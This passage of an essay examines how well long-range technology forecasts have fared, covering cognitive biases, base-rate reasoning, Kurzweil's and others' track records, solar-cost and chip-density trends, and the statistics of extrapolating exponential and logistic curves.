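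The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear if people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy with this approach but not with Gigerenzer's wish to discredit the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported a similar effect. In one problem, 65% of people committed the conjunction fallacy when asked what percentage of men in a survey had suffered heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered one. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Forecasters can use this method by asking how many of 100 similar predictions would come true, although it is hard to say which predictions are similar when they concern a machine that nobody has built.

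People may also trust forecasts too much because they remember the successful ones better than the failures. The nearest experimental evidence is about a slightly different question, how people remember the probabilities they gave. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to several months later, when the visits were over, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates.

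For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The tendency was stronger after a few months than after two weeks. The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers suggests that a student who had given such an event a 10% chance would remember giving it about 58%. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% of the students tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

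A futurist with this sort of memory would sincerely believe that they had foreseen the internet, and would trust their feeling about molecular machines too much. They would also overstate their record to anyone who asked, without meaning to. The experiment doesn't show that people forget failed predictions altogether, because Fischhoff and Beyth reminded the students of every outcome on the list.

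Forecasters often benefit from being believed, for example when they are raising money, applying for grants or selling books. Some exaggerate on purpose. Others entered the field because they already expected great things of it, so the people who know most about a technology are often the most hopeful about it. These arguments infer bias from motive, and the evidence for them is mainly individual cases. The head of RCA's laboratories described a typing machine that would take dictation, and an AT&T manager expected a digital telephone network everywhere within four years. Both were predicting the success of their own companies' work.

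Yudkowsky mentions a case in which someone with a motive to exaggerate made a correct forecast. In 1913 the American authorities accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud for selling shares in his Radio Telephone Company. He had said that the human voice would cross the Atlantic "before many years", and his accusers called such statements absurd and deliberately misleading. In 1915 engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. De Forest's interest in the outcome was a good reason to give his word little weight, but it wasn't evidence about what radio could do.

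### What a charge of bias can prove

The same reasoning applies to sceptics. Suppose a critic says that molecular machines will never exist, purely because they sound strange. She would have said this whether or not the machines were coming, so her opinion is not evidence either way. Someone who had lowered their estimate because of her should raise it back to where it was, which may still be very low, but her bias is no reason to raise it further.

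An enthusiast can also accuse a critic of the absurdity heuristic, conservatism and failure of nerve, and the critic can accuse the enthusiast of the conjunction fallacy, selective memory and a financial interest. Both might be right about each other's biases without learning anything about the chemistry involved.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, dismissing ideas as absurd has worked less well than admitting ignorance and spreading one's belief evenly over the possibilities. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky was thinking of absurd things that have happened, a highly selective sample, and doubted that the claim would hold for all the predictions people made in 1900. Another quoted a remark attributed to Carl Sagan, that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers but "also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

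A third commenter supplied figures for testing the claim. Suppose that "absurd" means a 1% chance, and that one in ten of the claims a sceptic calls absurd comes true. A standard way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened. For ten claims, the sceptic gets 0.99^9 × 0.01, or about 0.009. Someone who says "I don't know" and gives every claim 50% gets 0.5^10, or about 0.001. Someone who gives every claim 10% does best, with about 0.039.

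In this example the sceptic is badly overconfident but still scores nine times as well as the person who professes ignorance, who wins only if more than about 15% of the supposedly absurd claims come true. If "absurd" means a one-in-a-million chance, that threshold falls to about 5%. Yudkowsky's claim may be true of some kinds of prediction, but it depends on how often absurd-sounding predictions succeed, and he gives no figures for that.

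Most strange-sounding claims are surely false, since they are easy to invent and many contradict one another. There are also too many to study each one seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* asks how to dismiss such claims without repeating the mistake of someone who refuses to think about evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. One answer is to trust other people to challenge us when we dismiss something too quickly. The essay rejects this as a coward's way out, like answering a child's maths question with "ask a grown-up".

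It is better to count strangeness once, through the base rate, which is how often claims of that kind have come true. After that, the estimate should change only with evidence, including what people know about the mechanism. The table shows an example with invented numbers, starting with 1,000 claims that all sound as strange as molecular machines and all name a date thirty years away. In this example, 60% of the claims that come true have a well-documented growth trend behind them, compared with 10% of those that fail. Among the claims with such a trend, half of the successes and 5% of the failures also have a working prototype of the hardest part.

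| Claims considered (invented numbers) | Come true | Fail | Chance of coming true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 strange claims | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Those with a growth trend | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Those with a growth trend and a prototype | 6 | 5 | 55% |

The growth trend makes the claim more than five times as likely, which is enough to take it seriously, but it is still probably false. The prototype makes it slightly more likely than not. A known mechanism can also count against a claim. If the machine would have to create energy from nothing, a growth trend and a persuasive demonstration should hardly move the estimate, because a mistake or a trick would explain the demonstration far better than a working machine would.

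The first row already accounts for how absurd the claim feels, because that feeling determined which claims to compare it with. Someone who reaches 55%, notices that molecular machines still sound ridiculous, and divides the odds by ten has counted the strangeness twice and ends up back at 11%. An enthusiast makes the opposite mistake by starting at 50% on the grounds that sceptics are biased. The same evidence would then take the enthusiast to 98%.

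The base rate is the least certain number in the calculation. If only two in 1,000 such claims come true, the trend and the prototype together raise the chance to 11% instead of 55%. Lists of famous successes or blunders cannot settle which figure is closer. To find out, someone has to collect forecasts recorded in advance and count both the failures and the successes.

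## How past technology forecasts turned out

Scoring old forecasts can show whether people who extended growth curves did better than people who expected the growth to stop. The ideal test would ask both groups the same questions and score every answer. Nobody seems to have done this for long-range technology forecasts, so the evidence comes from collections whose compilers chose and scored forecasts by different rules. One man's success rate was 7% or 86%, depending on which of his forecasts were selected and how they were scored.

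### Famous dismissals

According to a popular story, Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. Nobody has found a record of the remark. IBM traces the story to 1953, when his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders that the company had expected five orders from a sales trip for a new model and got eighteen. In another story, Bill Gates said that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. Gates denies it, and nobody has produced a source.

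Other dismissals are real. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's CEO, said in 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting any significant market share. But people who expected growth to continue have made equally bad forecasts. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought population growth would outrun the food supply, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in a 2022 blog post, reports that Ehrlich later changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s".

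Both sides can pick examples that suit them, as people do when they tell the search-engine story. Futurists can build a reputation the same way. Luu points out that someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right has a success rate of 4%, but looks like a great predictor if they mention only the 20. A fair test needs a rule for choosing forecasts that doesn't depend on how they turned out, such as taking every edition of an annual report.

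### Solar power and birth rates

The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* includes projections of how much solar capacity the world will add. The Dutch energy researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the projections from successive editions against actual additions. In edition after edition, the analysts projected that yearly additions would level off or fall slightly, and then additions rose again. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses Hoekstra's chart as an example of forecasters who keep expecting a trend to flatten.

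The world added about 17 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2010, 50 in 2015, 140 in 2020 and well over 400 in 2023. A forecaster who expected additions to stay at their 2010 level would have been too low by a factor of three by 2015. The same assumption made in 2015 would have been almost as far off by 2020, and one made in 2020 would have been off by a factor of three by 2023. The agency's 2010 edition projected that the world's total capacity would reach about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that figure in early 2015 and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2024.

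These projections amount to linear extrapolation, because adding the same amount every year makes the total grow in a straight line. But exponential growth bias is not an obvious explanation, since the agency's analysts had the data and could do the arithmetic. The agency says its main scenarios show what would follow from policies governments have already adopted or announced, and are not forecasts. That explains part of the shortfall, since governments kept adding new support for solar power. It doesn't explain why the analysts kept underestimating how fast costs would fall, and readers who treated the scenarios as forecasts could still be misled.

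Extending the exponential curve would also have given a wrong forecast for solar power. The growth rate of solar deployment varied a great deal, although Astral Codex Ten writes that it was the same every year. Yearly additions rose from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000 to 17 in 2010, doubling about every 1.7 years. At that pace they would have reached almost 1,000 gigawatts in 2020, about seven times the real figure. A projection that held additions level at 17 gigawatts was too low by a factor of about eight, so the two methods were wrong by similar factors.

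Extending the curve in 2010 would have given a much better estimate of when yearly additions would reach 140 gigawatts than assuming they would stay level. The estimate would have been about 2015, which was five years too early, but level additions would never have reached 140 gigawatts at all.

United Nations demographers have made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. They have repeatedly projected that the decline was about to slow down, and the rates have kept falling. South Korea's rate fell from about 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. The demographers had some reason to expect a recovery, because rates in several European countries had fallen very low and then partly recovered. They were also right that a birth rate can't fall for ever. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, this doesn't mean the decline will end when forecasters start to feel it has gone too far.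 The essay suggests that South Korea's rate may now have levelled off, while rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

Astral Codex Ten chose these cases because the forecasters had expected growth or decline to slow sooner than it did. Luu's review includes a forecaster who expected growth to continue when it was about to stop. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler listed trends that he thought would transform society, and Luu says he tended to pick ones that were about to end. One was the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 4,000 soon afterwards. The airspeed record for jets then stopped rising in the 1970s, at about 2,200 miles an hour, because no country had enough reason to pay for a faster kind of aircraft.

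### The chess forecast

Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would beat the world chess champion. His *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) gives the deadline as 1998, while Luu gives it as 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the forecast was correct under either deadline.

The date was predictable because people had been measuring both the machines and the target for decades. Chess ratings are calculated from results, so programs that play against people can have them too. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, charts the best programs' ratings from 800 in 1956, which he compares to an infant's play, to over 2,700 in 1997, an average gain of about 46 points a year. Over the same period, the number of move sequences the machines could explore increased ten-millionfold, or about 23 doublings.

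Ratings rose roughly steadily as speed grew exponentially because looking one turn further ahead multiplied the programs' work by a roughly constant factor. The programs tried out possible moves, replies and replies to those replies, then scored the resulting positions. The factor is about six for a program that skips lines it can prove are pointless, so a ten-millionfold increase in speed lets it look about nine turns further ahead. Kurzweil estimated how far ahead a program would need to look to match the champion, then worked out when computers would be fast enough.

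The champion's rating hardly changed in the meantime, so the forecaster had a fixed target. Underestimating the champion by 200 points, a large gap in chess, would have made the forecast only about four years too early at the machines' average rate of improvement. Moravec credits that improvement to faster computers, but also to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Kurzweil's forecast therefore depended on programmers continuing to find such improvements at about the usual rate.

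Many people had expected a machine that could beat the champion to be intelligent in other ways too. In 1958 three pioneers of AI, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They reasoned that people need general intelligence to play chess well. But chess ratings were a good measure of intelligence only for human players. Deep Blue beat the champion with an enormous search, using chips built to process chess moves, which were no help with understanding a sentence or recognising a face.

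Moravec could reply that Deep Blue wasn't powerful enough. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* estimates that matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so the paper multiplies by that to get 100 trillion for all human behaviour. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 trillion, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The estimate could be roughly right as a minimum, but supercomputers reached comparable speeds in about 2005 and none behaved like a person. The third of the three steps, from reaching a level of computing power to having the capability, held for chess but failed for general intelligence, although the computing power came from the same trend.

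### Herbert Simon's timetable

In a 1957 speech, forty years before Deep Blue's victory, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

Simon's chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. His prediction about a theorem took roughly as long, if we count a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. He was off by a factor of four on both, twice the error that Gordon Bell admitted to in his own forecasts. Simon's most ambitious prediction had a deadline of 1985, when machines could do only a small fraction of human work.

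We can learn little about growth curves from these failures, because AI as a field was about a year old in 1957 and there was hardly any curve to extend. Simon had only a first success to go on. He and his colleagues had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of a famous logic textbook, and he expected similar methods to work on much harder problems. By the 1980s, forecasters had thirty years of chess ratings, which were good evidence of how fast programs improved.

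### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", together 86% of the total. He called 17 partly correct and three wrong.

Luu instead graded the predictions in Wikipedia's list, because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited that list in support of the 86%. He found four of 59 correct, or 7%. If he had included a few that he left out as doubtful, the result would have been seven of 62, or 11%. The Wikipedia list starts with a prediction for 1985 and includes many for 2019, so Luu was partly grading different and longer-range forecasts. But he and Kurzweil also disagreed about whether some very similar forecasts were correct.

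| Forecast | Kurzweil's reading | Luu's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Computers range in size from rings and pins to credit cards and books | Essentially correct, because some music players are not much bigger than a credit card | Wrong, because people used only the book-sized ones |
| Displays in glasses, or that project images onto the eye | Correct, because some army units use them and shoppers in Japan can buy them | Wrong, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999 |
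| Telephones translate between languages | Available as popular phone apps by December 2009 | Wrong, because translation was still hopeless in 2010 |

Kurzweil often counts a forecast as correct if at least some examples of what he predicted exist. He had predicted that computer databases would hold patients' lifetime records, and he marked this correct although only 38% of American doctors in a 2008 survey used even a partial electronic system. He explains that the prediction didn't say such records would be common. He had also predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence includes a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

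Kurzweil also reads some words very broadly. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. A simple test of such a reading is whether it would have made the forecast already true when he made it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* applies this test to his 2005 claim that computers would disappear as separate objects by 2010. If smartphones and similar devices count as computers disappearing, then computers had already disappeared when he made the claim, and many people in his audience probably had such a device in their pocket.

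Luu's rules are also harsh on detailed forecasts, because he marks a forecast wrong if any part of it fails. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks, the more important half of the forecast, were widely used by then. Luu still marked it wrong because genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, were not widely used.

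Luu also excluded forecasts he considered too poorly defined to mark, including one that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second by 2009. He concedes that this was technically true, but thinks peak speed is a silly way to measure a computer's performance. Even if he is right, peak speed is the kind of quantity Kurzweil's curves were meant to predict. Luu's 7% therefore reflects Kurzweil's predictions about the inventions and habits that would follow from faster computers much more than it reflects the curves themselves.

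Volunteers with no stake in Kurzweil's reputation gave him a score between these two. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results*, they marked his predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A commenter summed up the results as slightly under a third true, about a third false and the rest somewhere in between. The score depends partly on how the book is divided into predictions, and Armstrong found 172 where Kurzweil had found 147. One volunteer had to mark "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false and the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true. The second claim is trivial, but counting it separately gives Kurzweil one success out of two.

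Other forecasters who mark their own work also score well. In *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, another futurist reports that 66% of his forecasts were correct and 22% were essentially correct. Luu mentions another forecaster who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers gave him zero or one. The programmer Steve Yegge, by contrast, thought that people had been too generous about his nine predictions from 2004, half of which Luu marked as correct.

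### Karnofsky's more favourable reading

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, examined predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of the genre, and he assumed they were famous for entertaining fiction rather than accurate forecasts. The research firm Arb Research searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and scored them for accuracy. Of the predictions about events at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

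Getting half of a set of predictions right can be better than chance if the predictions were surprising. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He would have been wrong if astronauts had already landed or if nobody had sent a ship. He also correctly predicted that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read books. He wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

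Karnofsky cites similar figures for other forecasters. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's well-known 1967 book *The Year 2000* got about 45% of its forecasts right, according to graders. One reviewer thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90–95% confident, which would make them badly overconfident. Karnofsky prefers to judge overconfidence separately from accuracy. He thinks thoughtful people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, even if they express too much certainty.

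Some readers doubted that his choice of authors was as neutral as he thought. One commenter argued that science-fiction writers probably have to predict reasonably well to be remembered as great decades later, because bad predictions make their books look ridiculous. Another pointed out that Asimov was already a well-known futurist.

Luu objected mainly to the marking. Arb Research itself warned that the predictions were usually very vague and almost never said that a technology would pass a particular level by a particular year. But it marked as right some statements that something "may well" happen, which nothing could have proved wrong. Karnofsky also left near misses out of his percentages. A writer with ten clear successes, ten clear failures and ten near misses would therefore score 50%, compared with 33% if near misses counted as failures. Luu still found that the three writers did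 much better than the futurists whose predictions he had marked himself.

Individual marks were questionable too. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a giant radar network with an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb Research first marked this prediction correct, partly because planes have autopilots, but changed the mark to ambiguous after a commenter objected that the prediction was wrong.

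Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how to read an assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false, and that false and weakly false predictions together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects that these figures count individual votes, even though the volunteers chose which predictions to assess. When he averaged the votes for each prediction, only three of the 105 came closest to "true", while 32 came closest to "false". Averaging makes both ratings rarer, because one dissenting vote can move a prediction out of either category. By either method, Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts failed much more often than they succeeded, whereas his ten-year forecasts had succeeded and failed about equally often.

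### Which kinds of claim did well

The people who relied most on growth curves did badly overall in Luu's review. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims, has won all 23 of his settled bets. He was sometimes lucky. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. His method also can't reveal a large change until it is almost certain, so a forecaster could match his perfect record and still miss every important invention. Someone with a score as low as Kurzweil's may have foreseen a few of them.

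Forecasts of measured quantities did best, especially when people judged them by how many years off they were. Kurzweil predicted that the top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine was still almost eight times too slow, and a critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong". IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012, and Kurzweil describes his error as a few years. Both were right, because supercomputers were doubling in speed about once a year, so a machine eight times too slow was about three years behind.

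Even for measured quantities, a forecaster has to check that the growth is exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people would gain time faster than they used it up. Luu found that the actual increase was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that it was steady or slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

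Forecasts of how people would use a technology did worse. Dixon was roughly right in 1998 that phone lines would keep getting cheaper, but concluded that homes would have a large number of them by 2005 without a good account of why people would want them. People had little use for more lines once they had mobile phones and the internet, both of which Dixon also expected to spread.

Forecasts that were otherwise sound often got the date wrong. A commenter looking back from about 2020 noted that several of Kurzweil's software predictions, such as live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation, had only just come true. The commenter thought he had been too optimistic mainly about hardware and biology. This counts against the idea that his hardware curves made him a good forecaster, since nobody could have derived the progress in translation from the methods of 1999.

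Trying to correct other people's mistakes did not reliably help either. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier writers had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop in its first decades, so in 1981 he predicted many space colonies by about 2010 and a fleet of reusable craft that could carry several hundred million people a year. But he could not tell from their mistake whether anyone would pay for the next decades of spaceflight.

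Social effects were the hardest to forecast, though forecasters could easily claim afterwards to have predicted them. Toffler expected companies and governments to replace their hierarchies with loose temporary teams between 1995 and 2020. Some companies did become less hierarchical, but others used computers to watch their workers more closely. Kurzweil says he foresaw communication networks sweeping away the Soviet Union. The passage he reprints from his earlier book describes the dilemma facing Soviet leaders, who needed computers but feared free communication. But it also says computers may lead either to a flowering of individual expression or to "efficient and effective totalitarian control", depending on who controls them.

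## How long exponential trends last

The best objection to extending a growth curve is that nothing in a finite world can grow exponentially forever. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and lily pads run out of room on a lake. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits ejects two neutrons, which split two more atoms. The reaction stops when it uses up its fuel or the explosion blows the fuel apart. Bess writes that the doubling works for many hundreds of cycles, but 85 doublings would be enough to split all of the roughly 2.6 × 10^25 atoms in ten kilograms of uranium.

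The objection that exponential growth must eventually end is correct, but it doesn't establish when. Someone forecasting a capability needs to know whether growth will end before the quantity reaches the level that capability requires.

### The logistic curve and its ceiling

The simplest model of growth that runs into a limit is the S-shaped logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which y reaches half of it, and r sets the initial rate of growth. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, so y is almost equal to K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is pure exponential growth.

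Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − y/K. The logistic curve therefore falls short of the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, and its growth rate drops by the same fraction. At 10% of the ceiling, for example, it is 10% below the exponential. The table shows this for a quantity that at first doubles every 24 months.

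| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Growth still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 24 months | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10% | 27 months | 10-fold |
| 20% | 20% | 30 months | 5-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 48 months | 2-fold |
| 90% | 90% | 20 years | 1.1-fold |

If the doubling time has lengthened from 24 months to 30, the quantity may already have reached a fifth of its ceiling, or the change may just be noise in the data. By the time the slowdown is obvious, at around half the ceiling, the quantity can double only once more.

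Suppose two technologies both start at about 1 and at first double every two years, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000. After 14 years they have reached 113 and 128, a difference that one bad year could explain. After 30 years they are at 970 and about 24,700. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to the first 14 years will get a ceiling, because every logistic curve has one, but those years provide very little information about where it is.

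Epidemic forecasters can count the people who might catch the disease, but few technologies have a known upper limit like that. Forecasters who guess the limit can easily predict, as the yearly solar projections did, that growth will level off at about the point the technology has just reached.

### Testing extrapolation on past data

Another approach is to ignore the ceiling and check how well simple extrapolation has worked for many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It measured progress by inflation-adjusted unit cost.

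Nagy and colleagues compared six proposed laws by hindcasting, or backtesting. They fitted each law to the data available by some past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened later. Two laws came out close together near the top. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. The other was Wright's law, which comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. It did slightly better over long periods. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

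The two laws performed almost equally because production usually grew exponentially too. If total output doubles every three years, a fixed percentage saving per doubling is the same as a fixed percentage saving every three years. The laws' predictions differ when production stops growing. Suppose manufacturers have doubled their yearly output every year, so that their total output so far is about twice the latest year's. If yearly output then stays level, the total takes two years to double, then four, then eight. If Wright's law is right, costs will stop falling exponentially once demand levels off, even if engineers are nowhere near a physical limit.

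Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever the shock left it. The shocks accumulate, so the cost can wander a long way from the original trend line. If s is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

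s² × (τ + τ²/m)

One part of the forecast error comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. The other comes from misjudging the drift, and this error repeats in every future year. The second part becomes larger than the first when the forecast covers more years than the data.

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Using only six years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because shocks persist, so one good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs in the next year's change.

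Their forecast for solar modules started from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt of capacity and drew on 33 yearly price changes. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with a typical shock of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 15%. A shock of that size is larger than the 10% gap between a logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling and the exponential it first follows.

For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle estimate is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15. The bracket in the error formula is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by 0.15 gives a typical error of 0.76, which rises to 1.03 after allowing for persistent shocks. Two such errors correspond to dividing or multiplying the price by nearly 8, so the 95% range is about $0.02 to $1.18. There is about a 5% chance that the price will be as high as in 2013, because that would be 1.65 typical errors above the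 middle estimate.

The highest price in this range is about sixty times the lowest, even though solar modules have one of the better-documented trends. We can already check the forecast as far as 2024, for which the same method gives a middle estimate of $0.27 and a range of about $0.06 to $1.28. By the end of that year, Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly ten cents a watt, or about eight cents in 2013 dollars, and the worldwide average was somewhat higher. Prices had fallen much faster than the trend but were still within the forecast range.

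The wider results are good evidence that exponential trends in cost often last another decade or two. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, as we would expect if some curves were beginning to flatten. However, few of their records were long enough to test this.

The choice of technologies probably makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This test excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, and crude oil, whose cost had no clear trend. They also relied on whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep records of products that survive.

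Exponential improvement is also often slow. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the cost of a transistor halved every 1.4 years and that of a solar module every seven, while the cost of milk in the United States took about 35 years to halve. Knowing that a technology improves exponentially is therefore little help in predicting what it will be able to do in thirty years.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues calculated similar error ranges for Wright's law in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and tested them on 51 products. Their tests used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Wright's law has the advantage that forecasters can use it to compare policies, provided that making more of something causes its cost to fall. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and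 colleagues used it to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers under different rates of construction. They concluded that switching to clean energy quickly would probably save money. If they are right, governments can partly choose how long the exponential fall in these costs lasts.

### Successive S-curves

An exponential trend can last a long time if engineers keep finding new technologies to replace those that level off, as Kurzweil expected. The trend is then a series of S-curves, each starting near the top of the last. The record for the fastest aircraft followed this pattern for several decades and then stopped rising.

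Propellers become inefficient as their tips approach the speed of sound. A propeller-driven Messerschmitt set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, and no aircraft with a piston engine officially beat it for thirty years. Jets raised the record from 975 km/h in 1945 to 3,331 km/h in 1965, doubling it about every 11 years. The American SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h in 1976, a record that still stands. If the post-war growth had continued, the record in 2026 would be about 140,000 km/h, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

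Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type of engine, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. The economist's prediction was harder because a faster aircraft already existed, although people had little use for one. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at about 7,270 km/h. It didn't qualify for the airspeed record because it hadn't taken off under its own power.

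Chips have gone through a longer series of new technologies. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, using the densest product in each year from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves of growth. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They link the waves to inventions such as a new type of transistor in the 1960s and printing circuits with deep ultraviolet light in the 1990s.

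From the first wave to the last, the ceiling rose about 14-fold every eight years, or doubled every 2.2 years. Growth looks close to exponential over the whole period, but over a few years it might look explosive or absent. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) fits a similar series of S-curves to counts of AI systems and papers.

The successors arrived partly through planning. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development, so the curve was partly a target that companies spent money to meet. This makes the past trend more reliable than a coincidence, but the trend also depends on companies still finding the target worth the expense.

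### The dispute over Moore's law

The researcher Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether chips had followed an exponential trend at all. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he pointed out that people had kept changing the law. Moore first said the number of components on a chip would double every year, then changed this to every two years in 1975, while popular accounts settled on 18 months. Tuomi argued that the common versions didn't fit the data, and that people had stretched a claim about components to cover computer performance and even social change. Kurzweil replied in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003) that many measures of computing had plainly grown exponentially, whatever their exact doubling times.

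Intel's processors show why Tuomi and Kurzweil could both claim support. The first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is about 14 doublings in 29 years, or one about every 25 months. Tuomi was right that the popular version of Moore's law was badly wrong, since doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion transistors, 36 times too many. But the actual increase was still 18,000-fold, which supports Kurzweil's point that growth far exceeded anything linear extrapolation would have suggested.

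The dispute is partly about how much the doubling time can change before growth no longer counts as exponential. If forecasters can choose a new doubling time whenever the old one fails, they can describe almost any rising curve as exponential, but they can no longer use that description to predict anything.

Burg and Ausubel tested this by fitting two models to their density data. The first used two exponential periods, with density doubling every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards. The second used two logistic curves. On a standard score that penalises extra complexity, where lower is better, the logistic model scored −40 and the exponential one −26, a large difference. A version with all six waves scored −46.

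This supports Tuomi on the details, but the method may exaggerate the waves. Companies release chips in generations, so the highest chip density each year will rise in steps even if the steps follow a perfect exponential. The steps hardly matter for a thirty-year forecast, since a three-year flat period can delay a capability by about three years at most.

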